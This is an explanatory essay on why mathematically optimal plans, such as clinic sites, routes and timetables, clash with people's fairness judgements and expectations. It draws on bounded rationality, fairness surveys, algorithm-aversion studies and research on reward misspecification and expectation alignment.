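# Why mathematically optimal decisions can clash with what people expect

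## What an optimiser minimises and what people expect of it

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best of many possible plans, where a formula defines "best". Bus companies use it to draw routes, school districts to set hours, cities to time traffic signals, employers to write work schedules and transplant services to allocate organs. The software, called an optimiser, can compare far more plans than a human planner could.

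People who live with the resulting plan may still find it unfair, or just odd. Some ignore or change it, and others get it withdrawn, as parents in Boston did with a computer-generated schedule of school hours. Engineers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations of this clash, and they disagree about who should give way. A few terms need defining to follow the disagreement, partly because "optimal" and "expect" are easy to misread.

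### Objective, constraint, optimum

The objective function is the formula that gives every plan a number. The optimiser looks for the lowest number if it measures a cost and the highest if it measures a benefit. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Calling a plan optimal means only that it has the best value of the objective function among the plans that meet the constraints. An optimal plan can be cruel or silly if nobody wrote the relevant consideration into the formula or the constraints.

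*It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), an interview study of 15 people who build optimisation models, gives the example of a factory that earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. Its teams can make at most 20 colour and 30 black-and-white printers a day, and both types need a machine that can handle only 35 printers a day in total. Profit is the objective function, and the three limits are constraints. The optimum is 20 colour printers and 15 black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050 a day.

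The owner wanted profit and the formula measures profit, so there is little to dispute. The decision is harder when the losses fall on different people, because somebody has to decide whose losses count and how much. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) call this a value choice that the optimiser cannot make for its user. They add that it would be a fallacy to infer what ought to happen from a model's optimum.

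### One clinic and three optimal sites

Suppose 100 people live along a road, 90 at kilometre 0 and 10 at kilometre 30. The health service can afford one clinic and can build it anywhere on the road.

An obvious objective is total travel, measured in person-kilometres (one person travelling one kilometre). With the clinic at kilometre 0, the ninety don't travel and the ten travel 30 km each, which makes 300 person-km. Moving the clinic one kilometre towards the ten cuts their total travel by 10 person-km but adds 90 person-km for the ninety. The same is true of every further kilometre, so kilometre 0 is the optimum.

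Squaring each person's distance before adding makes long trips count for much more than short ones: lengthening a trip from 2 km to 3 adds 5 to the sum, while lengthening one from 27 km to 28 adds 55. Moving the clinic from kilometre 2 to kilometre 3 therefore lowers the sum, because it adds 450 for the ninety and subtracts 550 for the ten. Moving it one kilometre further would add 630 and subtract only 530, so the optimum is kilometre 3, where total travel is 540 person-km.

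A planner could instead minimise the longest trip anyone has to make. Only the people with the longest trips then affect the choice, and the clinic goes at the midpoint, kilometre 15, where total travel is 1,500 person-km.

| What the planner minimises | Clinic at | Trip for each of the 90 | Trip for each of the 10 | Total travel | Sum of squared distances | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
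| Total travel | km 0 | 0 km | 30 km | 300 | 9,000 | 30 km |
| Squared distance | km 3 | 3 km | 27 km | 540 | 8,100 | 27 km |
| Longest trip | km 15 | 15 km | 15 km | 1,500 | 22,500 | 15 km |

Each site has the lowest figure in its own column but not in the other two. More computing power would not settle the choice, because all three answers are already exact. Other powers of distance give other sites. Cubing the distances puts the clinic at kilometre 7.5, and raising them to the tenth power puts it at about 13.2. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) follows a common convention in treating total distance as a measure of efficiency, maximum distance as a measure of fairness, and the powers in between as trade-offs.

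The total is contentious because it stays the same whoever bears the burden. If 50 people lived at each end of the road, total travel would be 1,500 person-km wherever the clinic stood. If one person moved, so that 51 lived at kilometre 0 and 49 at kilometre 30, the optimum would be kilometre 0, at 1,470 person-km. That is 2% less travel than at the midpoint, but 49 people would travel 30 km and the rest none, whereas at the midpoint everyone would travel 15 km. *Equality of What?*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1979), makes the general version of this objection against utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best state of affairs is the one with the largest sum of well-being. By that standard, the smallest gain in the total outweighs even blatant inequality in its distribution.

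Changing the formula can shift the burden from one group to another. *$L_1$ versus $L_2$ Clustering* (Gravin and Jia, 2026) places two centres on a line with 10,000 points at −1, another 10,000 at 0 and ten at 100. If the points are people and the centres are clinics, minimising total distance puts a clinic in each large village and leaves the ten people 100 units from the nearest one. Minimising total squared distance gives the ten their own clinic, while the other 20,000 share one halfway between their villages. Total distance rises tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, and it is not obvious whether the result is fairer.

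Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, give a similar example on a map, with one facility and three groups of clients. Minimising total distance leaves one group with an average trip of 0.21 (in the map's units) and another with 0.89. Minimising the largest of the three group averages instead lowers the worst-off group's average to 0.55 but raises the average over all clients from 0.35 to 0.48. The researchers propose computing a short list of plans that includes a near-optimal one for every formula in the family, so that officials can compare actual sites instead of debating exponents.

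Minimising the longest trip is not always fair. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (2019) describes two villages one unit apart, each home to at least a third of the population, with the remaining people at two distant points in opposite directions. Whether an optimiser minimises the total distance, the sum of squared distances or the longest trip, it places one of three clinics at each distant point and leaves the two villages to share the third. On a proportional view of fairness, the village without a clinic has enough people to claim one of its own.

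A planner who likes none of these formulas can keep total travel as the objective and add a limit on how far any one person travels. If the limit is 20 km, the clinic must be between kilometres 10 and 20, and total travel is lowest at kilometre 10 (1,100 person-km). Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026) study constraints of this type in *Individually Fair Facility Location*, where each client has a radius within which there must be an open facility. Someone has to choose the limit, however, and no site on this road meets a limit below 15 km.

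### Two complaints, and two senses of "expect"

People who dislike an optimal plan may complain that it is inequitable, meaning that its burdens fall on the wrong people, or that it is unnatural, meaning that no person would have planned it that way.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) gives examples of optimal decisions that are inequitable. After a disaster, sending repair crews to cities first restores power to the most households soonest, but it can leave rural areas without power for a very long time. Traffic signals that minimise total delay can make drivers on minor side streets wait impracticably long. Unequal burdens can also build up without any central plan. Gupta and colleagues map Mississippi's "medical deserts", areas with poor access to a pharmacy. Majority-Black census areas make up about 35% of the state's census areas but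 61% of its deserts. The paper links pharmacy deserts to the closure of local shops that could not cover their rising costs.

A decision can seem unnatural even when it harms nobody. A timetable with buses at 7:52, 8:07 and 8:31 may serve everybody well and still look wrong to a person who would have written 8:00 and 8:30. On the clinic road, the complaints of unnaturalness and inequity apply to different sites. Kilometre 0 is the natural choice because nearly everyone lives there, but the ten people at the far end may well call it inequitable. A clinic at kilometre 15 gives everyone the same trip, but it stands in empty country, 15 km from its nearest patient, and few human planners would think of putting it there.

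Model builders treat a strange-looking plan as a possible sign of error. Lawless and colleagues found that developers check a plan with informal "sniff tests", looking for anything implausible. One developer described hunting for the combination of data and constraints behind a "non intuitive" solution. Sometimes there is an error, but sometimes the plan is just unfamiliar.

"Expectation" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a belief about what the system will do (a prediction) or a belief about what it ought to do (a moral demand). The ten people at kilometre 30 may predict that the clinic will go to the larger village, because that is where clinics always go, and also believe that it should not. A clinic at kilometre 3 would contradict their prediction and go a little way towards meeting their demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* makes a related distinction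 between descriptive theories, which predict the judgements people make, and normative theories, which set the standards for evaluating those judgements. A survey showing that most people expected a different plan is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measured predictions or demands.

### Limited thought and missing facts

People may misjudge a plan because of bounded rationality, which means deciding with limited time, memory and computing power, and so by shortcuts. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon objected to the "economic man" of theory, who has a clear picture of every option and the skill to calculate which is best. He saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. One shortcut is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching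 for the best. For example, a house seller who must answer each offer before the next arrives can accept the first offer of at least $15,000, having decided that price is acceptable, without working out the highest price the market would bear.

A party has incomplete information when it lacks facts relevant to the decision. Simon's account also covers this, but it helps to distinguish it from a limited ability to work through the facts, because the remedies differ. More time to think may help a planner who has all the facts but can't work through them, but it won't help one who doesn't know that the road floods in March.

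Both problems can affect the person judging the plan, the designer who wrote the formula and the system itself. A villager at kilometre 30 knows their own trip well and is unlikely to add up the other 99. Designers work with messy or missing data, and they often learn of a constraint only after showing somebody a finished plan. One designer whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed estimated that 99% of models have something missing.

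Optimisers have limits too. Choosing ten clinic sites from 100 candidates already allows about 17 trillion combinations. Dabas and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast deterministic algorithm for some problems can always find a plan whose cost is within a constant factor of the minimum. This holds even if trips may stretch to any fixed multiple of their limit below three. Their own algorithm lets trips stretch to as much as three times the limit and guarantees a cost of at most 1.725 times the minimum. In their experiments on real data it did far better, and over 99.8% of clients stayed within the original limit. In practice, software that people describe as optimal is often satisficing, in Simon's sense. One team in the interviews had a first model that ran for more than 24 hours, so they split the problem into stages and accepted approximate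 answers.

### Five views and three questions

Explanations of the clash between optimal plans and people's expectations fall into roughly five views, each with its own advice.

1. The plan is often a good one and people misjudge it, because they rely on shortcuts that mislead them.
2. People and the system work from different facts, so a plan that fits the data can fail on the ground, and an objection that makes sense locally can be wrong overall.
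3. The formula leaves out fairness or other values, and designers should write them in, using either of the routes that *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) describes: the objective function or the constraints.
4. Nobody can write all of those values down in advance, so the system should learn them from what people choose, for instance from delivery drivers who leave their planned routes.
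5. A good formula does not by itself entitle anyone to impose the result, so the people whom a plan affects must share in making it.

A person can hold several of these at once, and different cases may call for different ones. They pull apart on three questions, however.

One question is whether an objection is a mistake or evidence of a fault in the plan. This was the issue when the public reacted with disbelief to Oregon's first computed list of medical treatments. If objections are mostly mistakes, it makes sense to keep the plan and explain it better.

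Another consideration is how much total travel increases when people get what they expect. On the clinic road, moving the clinic from kilometre 0 to kilometre 3 adds 240 person-km to total travel and shortens the trip of each of the ten by 3 km. Moving it to kilometre 15 adds 1,200 person-km and halves their trips. A planner might readily accept one of these increases and refuse the other.

Feedback from people with limited time, memory and information may not reveal what they value. For example, a driver may leave the planned route because they know about a locked gate, prefer a quieter street, or wrongly believe that the detour is quicker, and the recorded detour looks the same in all three cases.

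## The case that people misjudge good decisions

People who say a computed plan looks wrong have rarely compared it with the alternatives, because there are too many. Some economists and psychologists conclude that a good plan will often look bad to the people it affects, and that their objections are usually weak evidence against it.

### Why nobody can check a route by eye

Suppose a van has to visit 20 stops and return to the first. From the first stop the driver has 19 choices, then 18, and so on, which makes 19 × 18 × … × 1 (written 19!) possible orders. This counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so if distances are the same both ways, there are 19!/2 different round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Checking a million of them every second would take about 1,900 years.

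Software can find the shortest route without checking every possible one. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 builds long routes out of short ones. When several partial routes leave the depot, visit the same set of stops and end at the same stop, only the shortest can be part of the best loop, so the computer discards the others. With 20 stops, this takes a few hundred million steps. A computer can do that in seconds, but no dispatcher could follow the steps to confirm the answer.

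Confirming that a plan is good enough is much easier than confirming that it is the best. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that calling an option satisfactory is a claim about that option alone, while calling it the best is also a claim about every other option. Someone looking at a route on a map can judge whether it is satisfactory, but to judge whether it is the best, they have to rely on visible features, such as whether the route crosses itself, doubles back or passes a stop without serving it.

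People have good reason to suspect a route that crosses itself or passes a stop without delivering. On a flat map with straight-line distances, the shortest loop never crosses itself, since a planner can always shorten a loop by replacing two crossing legs with two that don't cross. But real routes also have to follow streets and fit opening hours. A van that drives past a shop at 8:30 may seem to have made a mistake, when the shop opens at ten and the driver plans to deliver on the way back.

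Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality explains why such shortcuts usually work and when they stop working. His 1955 paper includes a rough experiment with two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, yet Simon found that he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100. He looked for positions that were clearly won and stopped once he found a good move, without checking whether it was the best. This method depends on recognising a won position, which a chess player has learned to do. A parent looking at a city-wide timetable for the first time hasn't learned to recognise a good one.

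People's standards also depend on what they are used to. In Simon's account, a person's aspiration level (the least they will settle for) rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A resident who has always had a bus stop outside the door may find a five-minute walk to the stop unacceptable, while a newcomer may think the same walk is fine.

People also tend to judge a plan by the part they know. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled studying Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s. Two agencies ran them jointly and seemed to agree on the goals, but argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve in either use. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation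 administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Simon called this subgoal identification. When people can't connect an action to the overall goal, they judge it by a smaller goal that they can connect it to.

### Moral rules of thumb

None of this shows that people are wrong when they call a plan unfair. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue for that claim in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They hold that governments should judge policies only by their effects on people's well-being. They accept that ideas of fairness are useful in daily life, because they restrain selfishness and encourage people to keep promises. But they argue that an official who gives fairness weight apart from its effect on well-being will sometimes choose a policy that leaves everybody worse off.

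A variation on the clinic road shows how this can happen. Suppose the 100 people are workers who rotate, each spending nine weeks out of ten at kilometre 0 and the tenth at kilometre 30. With the clinic at kilometre 0, a worker's average trip is 3 km. If an official insists that everyone have the same trip every week, the clinic must go at kilometre 15. Every trip is then 15 km, so all 100 workers travel farther on average.

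Kaplow and Shavell also have a general proof. Suppose an official ranks plan A above plan B purely because A is fairer, although each person is equally well off under both. If B then becomes better for everyone by a small enough amount, the official will still prefer A, even though everyone would be better off under the improved B. The proof assumes that a tiny gain cannot overturn the official's ranking. A defender of fairness can reject that assumption and let fairness count only where people's interests conflict.

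Interests do conflict in most disputes about optimal plans. On the original road, where nobody rotates, moving the clinic from kilometre 15 to kilometre 0 helps ninety people and hurts ten. Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't show which site is better, and they accept that a measure of social welfare may give extra weight to the worst off. They also count people's distaste for unfairness as a loss of well-being. Their argument therefore does little to justify a plan that minimises fuel or total travel, unless the planner can show that fuel or travel is a good stand-in for well-being.

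In *Moral heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people follow simple moral rules, such as "do not knowingly cause a death" or "punish betrayal", which work well in most situations but lead to mistakes in unusual ones. In one experiment he cites, people chose between two cars with different airbags. With one airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, even though it almost doubled the risk of death, apparently because they could not stand the thought of a safety device killing them.

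The psychologist Jonathan Baron collected similar cases in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994). Some people would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child even if the disease would kill more children. Baron thinks this happens because people learn a rule in situations where it has good consequences and then apply it in situations where it doesn't.

The airbag choice is easy to call a mistake because the people who made it raised their own risk of dying. An objection to a clinic site is harder to dismiss. We can check errors of arithmetic or probability against an independent answer. But we can say that the rule of thumb "share the burden" gives the wrong answer on this road only if we already know where the clinic should go, and the villagers disagree about that.

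### The price of a snow shovel

The best-known evidence on everyday fairness comes from telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who answered, 82% rated this unfair or very unfair, rather than acceptable or completely fair.

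Many economists would say that these people misjudged a good decision. After a storm there may be more buyers than shovels. At $15 the shovels go to whoever arrives first, including people who have an old one at home. At $20 some of those people stay away, leaving shovels for others who want them more, and suppliers have a reason to send extra stock. On this view, these people condemned a price that could help them because they followed a useful rule that protects customers from exploitation.

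Other answers in the surveys also suggest that people react to how a decision looks more than to its effects. When a company making a small profit cut wages by 7% in a recession without inflation, 62% called it unfair. When a company raised wages by 5% during 12% inflation, only 22% called it unfair, although the workers' buying power fell by about 6%. When a car dealer facing a shortage charged $200 above the list price, 71% objected, but only 42% objected when a dealer withdrew a $200 discount.

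But Kahneman and colleagues also found that the answers followed a fairly consistent rule. People think customers are entitled to the usual price and the firm to its usual profit, so a firm may pass on a loss but may not increase its profit by imposing one. Thus 79% accepted that a grocer could charge 30 cents more for lettuce after the wholesale price rose by 30 cents. In another question, a store found one last Cabbage Patch doll before Christmas and auctioned it, which 74% called unfair. When the researchers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the figure dropped to 21%. The doll went to the highest bidder in both versions, so most of the objectors must have minded who got the money, and showing that an auction is efficient does not answer that complaint.

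The shovel question also omits whether the store was running short, and the economists' argument depends on that. If the store had plenty of shovels, the higher price would only move $5 from each buyer to the store, so respondents who assumed it had plenty made no mistake about efficiency.

The researchers described their approach as purely descriptive and took no side on whether the public was right. They noted that people treat the usual price as a benchmark because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. Terms that seem unfair at first may come to seem fair with time. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) likewise treats market experience as a reference point for judgements of fairness. This gives some support to the view that people misjudge good plans, since resistance may fade as a new timetable becomes the usual one, but people may get used to a bad timetable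 in the same way.

Even a mistaken expectation can change which plan is optimal. In the same surveys, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In explaining Richard Thaler's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) wrote that such concerns have important implications for optimal firm behaviour. A store may make the most profit over ten winters by leaving the price at $15.

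### Algorithm aversion

Forecasting gives a cleaner test of whether people misjudge good decisions, because forecasts can later be checked against outcomes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, people played admissions officers at a business school. They were given eight facts about each real past applicant and predicted how that applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same data.

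Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment,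 average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably change people's confidence in themselves.

Here people did reject a better forecaster for a poor reason. That is directly relevant to complaints that a plan won't work, for example that a bus can't cover its route in 40 minutes. It is less relevant to complaints of unfairness, because nobody can later measure how much walking by one person is justified by a shorter ride for another.

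The finding is also narrower than citations of it suggest. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) observe that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general, although it measured what happens after people see an algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation*, their 2019 paper, reports that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since found both patterns in a review of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. If this pattern also holds for optimisers, people should resist optimised traffic signals less than optimised school hours, which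 affect each family's work and childcare differently. The pattern also makes a general prejudice against machines an unlikely explanation for most objections. People may be asking, often fairly, whether the system has taken their own case into account.

### Designers use shortcuts too

If the limits of human thinking are a reason to doubt people who object to a decision, that doubt applies equally to the people who designed it. Simon argued that professional planners face such limits too. They can find the best plan for a simplified world or a satisfactory plan for a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach was better in general.

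Simon's own work on factories optimized a simplified model. He and three colleagues wanted a rule for adjusting production and employment as orders fluctuated. The exact problem was too hard to compute, so they assumed that every cost rose with the square of some quantity, which made the best rule simple to calculate. The rule was optimal for the factory they had assumed but, by Simon's account, at best satisfactory for a real one. A foreman who disliked its advice might have been judging it by how the real factory worked.

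An optimal decision is also only the best of the options that someone included in the model. Simon gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the choices he allowed and kept trying to invent safer ones. Under the rules of the exercise this was a failure to answer, but it would have been useful in a real business. Residents who reject all three clinic sites and ask for a mobile clinic are doing much the same thing.

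The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that shortcuts can be more accurate than elaborate calculation, as well as easier. He builds on a part of Simon's theory that readers often overlook. Miłkowski (2016) notes in *Models of Environment* that the structure of a person's surroundings was one of the most important factors in Simon's account. For Gigerenzer, a shortcut is rational if it suits the environment where people use it.

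In 2009 the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared dividing savings equally among the available investments with 14 methods of computing an optimal portfolio. None of the 14 consistently did better on new data, because the methods computed portfolios as if chance patterns in past returns would continue. The researchers estimated that a standard method choosing among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform the equal split.

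Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who study the mind with computer models, defend shortcuts differently in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They keep the idea of an optimum but apply it to the method of deciding. The best method is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and thought it uses.

Suppose that options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each inspection reduces the final payoff by 0.01. The best of *k* randomly chosen options is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so the average payoff is *k*/(*k* + 1) − 0.01*k*. This is highest at *k* = 9, where it equals 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Someone who inspects 99 options finds one worth 0.99 on average, but the inspections subtract 0.99, leaving an average payoff of 0. Stopping after nine is best, even though a much better option probably remains among those not inspected.

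These defences help the objector less than they seem to. A person has good reason to stop after nine options if inspecting each one takes effort, but that reason no longer applies once a computer has inspected the rest. Gigerenzer's example also doesn't apply to every plan. Equal division does well because future returns are hard to estimate, whereas the distances between 20 stops hardly change from day to day. Rules of thumb deserve more respect where a plan depends on a forecast, such as how many passengers will use a new bus line. A longer search cannot help if the complaint is about the formula.

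### Keeping the plan and explaining it

If a plan is good and people misjudge it, the obvious remedy is to keep it, explain it and train its users. One useful way to explain it is to compare it with the plan people expected. For example, a dispatcher who dislikes a route that crosses itself could redraw it on screen without the crossing and see that the new route takes eleven minutes longer or reaches a pharmacy after it closes. With practice, the dispatcher would learn which odd-looking features matter.

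Showing people the system's track record may not be enough, since in the 2015 experiments people lost confidence in a model after watching it outperform them. Giving them some control worked better. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016; journal issue 2018) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% used it, and their adjustments averaged less than five percentiles.

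A later experiment in the same paper, with 816 people, varied how far participants could move the forecasts:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the group with none, because more of them used the model. But more freedom did not always help. In an experiment on airline passengers, people who could freely rewrite half of the model's forecasts did no better than people who could change none. This suggests that a planner could let a driver swap two neighbouring stops but not redraw the whole route, though only field studies of overrides can show whether that works outside the laboratory.

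It is a little worrying that two percentiles of control did almost as much as ten. The model in these experiments was good and the researchers described it truthfully, but the technique doesn't require either. A company could offer the same token adjustment to win acceptance for a bad schedule.

An explanation can also make a decision seem fairer without giving a real reason for it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters refusing a daycare place, a university place or an asylum seeker's transfer. Some letters gave no reason, and some gave a specific one, such as that the daycare centres the mother had named were full. Others contained an empty sentence saying that the decision followed the applicable regulations. On a seven-point scale, the specific reason raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions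 by 1.22 points, and the empty sentence raised it by 0.30. For university refusals signed by a human official, the empty sentence raised perceived fairness about as much as the specific reason did, and more than a statement of the actual admission rule.

The applicants got the same refusal whichever letter they received, so the higher ratings can't reflect a better decision. A defender of explanation can answer that human officials also use empty phrases, and that specific reasons had a larger effect overall. People can also check specific reasons. A mother who reads that three centres are full can phone them, but she can't check a reference to "applicable regulations". People could check an explanation of an optimal plan in the same way if it gave the objective function, the constraints and the cost of the plan they had expected. To guard against blind acceptance, trainers could mix flawed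 plans with good ones and grade users on how many flawed ones they catch.

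## The case that people and the system know different things

Keeping a plan and explaining it makes sense only if the plan is good. Whether it is good depends on facts about roads, opening hours and people's lives, and neither the software nor the people it serves have all of them. A plan and an objection to it can therefore conflict even when both are reasonable given the facts available to each side. A passenger may call a bus's detour pointless because they don't know about roadworks on the usual street. Or the software may choose a road that floods every March because it lacks information that drivers on the route have.

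The passenger needs to hear about the roadworks and the planners about the flood, even though the two objections look the same from outside.

### How facts go missing from a model

Models lack facts like the March flood for ordinary reasons. Lawless and colleagues interviewed developers, who said clients could be vague or even contradictory when they first described a problem. Managers, engineers and end users each knew part of the problem, and those with hands-on knowledge could be hard to reach. Some data was in old computer systems that nobody had connected. Other data, such as the probabilities of chance events, often didn't exist, so developers made simplifying assumptions or asked an expert. They also left things out on purpose so that the software would finish running in time.

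Such gaps in the model often surface only when somebody sees a draft plan, so responding to objections at that stage is part of building the model. A team that treated them as misunderstandings would lose information. Later objections may also be informative, for instance when delivery drivers know about a gate that isn't on any map.

The researchers recruited six of the 15 developers through personal contacts and did not interview the people who live with the plans. The study explains how omissions happen, but it can't be used to estimate how many complaints point to one.

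Clients can't list everything they want at the start. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but did not mention quality, perhaps because it never occurred to them that the robot might use bad leaves. Asking "Is that all you want?" would not have helped, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going differently, such as the need to make tea with water.

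### A formal account of the mismatch

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines this idea formally. It describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the starting state. The machine has one such description, and the person has another, made up of their beliefs about the machine and its surroundings.

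The person gives the machine a reward function, an objective function that assigns a number to each action in each state. The machine then looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state) with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

An expectation here means a demand, expressed as a limit on how often the policy visits certain states. "Never drive through the flood" requires a frequency of zero, and "stop at the hospital" requires one above zero. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that many demands can be written this way, not that people think of them as numbers.

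A reward function is *human-sufficient* if, in the person's version of the task, every policy they think the machine might choose would meet all their expectations. It is *misspecified* if it is human-sufficient but at least one policy that is optimal in the machine's version breaks an expectation. The person has made no error of logic, because the reward is right for the world as they understand it.

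In their example, a machine has two switches, A and B. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the machine can do nothing more once it reaches either state. The supervisor wants the safe state, but she thinks A leads to it when B does. Let *a* be the reward for pressing A and *b* the reward for pressing B. If *a* is larger, the reward looks right to her, but the machine presses A and ends up in the unsafe state. If *b* is larger, the machine reaches the safe state, but she would reject that reward because she thinks it leads to the unsafe one. If the two are equal, the machine may press either switch.

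No choice of *a* and *b* both looks right to her and reliably gives her what she wants. This example proves the paper's main theorem, that for some tasks, every reward function that satisfies the person in their own version of the task is misspecified in the machine's. Methods that search for the person's one "true" reward function can't succeed on such a task. But her expectations apply unchanged in the machine's version, since "reach the safe state" means the same in both.

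The example depends on the machine taking no action in the end states, which means the supervisor can attach rewards only to the switches. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the machine would press B and her confusion would do no harm. A dispatcher who penalises the river road, wrongly believing that it is the one that floods, has the same problem. Penalising driving through floodwater instead would avoid it, provided the model records where the water is. The theorem is therefore partly an argument for describing outcomes instead of methods, though the tea example shows that people also describe outcomes incompletely.

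### Asking about what people left unsaid

The 2024 paper also gives a procedure for recovering a person's expectations. The procedure assumes that the machine knows the person's version of the task, that the person expects the machine to choose an optimal policy, and that every expectation is either "never go there" or "go there at some point".

1. In the person's version of the task, the algorithm finds the states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which might be required. Other states can be neither, because the person accepted the reward believing that any of these policies would be fine.
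2. In the machine's version, it looks for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possibly required ones. If there is one, the machine uses it without asking anything.
3. If there isn't, the algorithm picks out the states that stand in the way, asks the person whether they matter, and searches again. It stops when it finds a policy or runs out of possibilities.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of simulated grid, with up to 144 cells. In each, the simulated person was wrong about something, such as where the obstacles were or whether there was a moving walkway. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. A simplified version of an older method, which treats the stated reward as a clue to a single true reward, took less than a second but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations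 on average.

The new method broke none, as the mathematics guarantees when the machine has the person's beliefs right and gets correct answers. Both conditions held in the tests because a program supplied the beliefs and the answers. Real people may give wrong answers, and it is hard to know exactly what somebody believes about a bus network.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, partly remove the second difficulty by working from a set of beliefs the person might hold. They study what people leave unsaid because it seems unavoidable. A tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro may ask only for a route to the art museum, assuming it will cross the river and pass through the centre. If the system suggests the metro, the tourist will reach the museum without seeing the river or the centre.

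Their method lists the places that the tourist might think every route must pass, then asks as few questions as it can to find out whether some route includes all the places that matter. On grids of 64 cells, it needed 3.2 questions on average. Asking about every candidate took 11.6 questions in three of the four test environments. The researchers have not yet tried the method with users.

### Telling people what the system knows

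When the person lacks facts that the system has, somebody has to decide which ones to supply. A transport database may differ from a passenger's picture of the city in hundreds of ways, most of them irrelevant to the plan in dispute. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes finding the smallest set of corrections that would make the plan optimal in the person's picture too.

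Suppose a passenger thinks the direct street takes 10 minutes and the detour 13. The system has data on roadworks that add five minutes to the direct street and a new traffic light that adds one to the detour, so the actual times are 15 and 14. Mentioning the roadworks is enough to get the passenger to accept the detour, because they then compare 15 minutes with 13. Mentioning only the traffic light would make the detour look worse.

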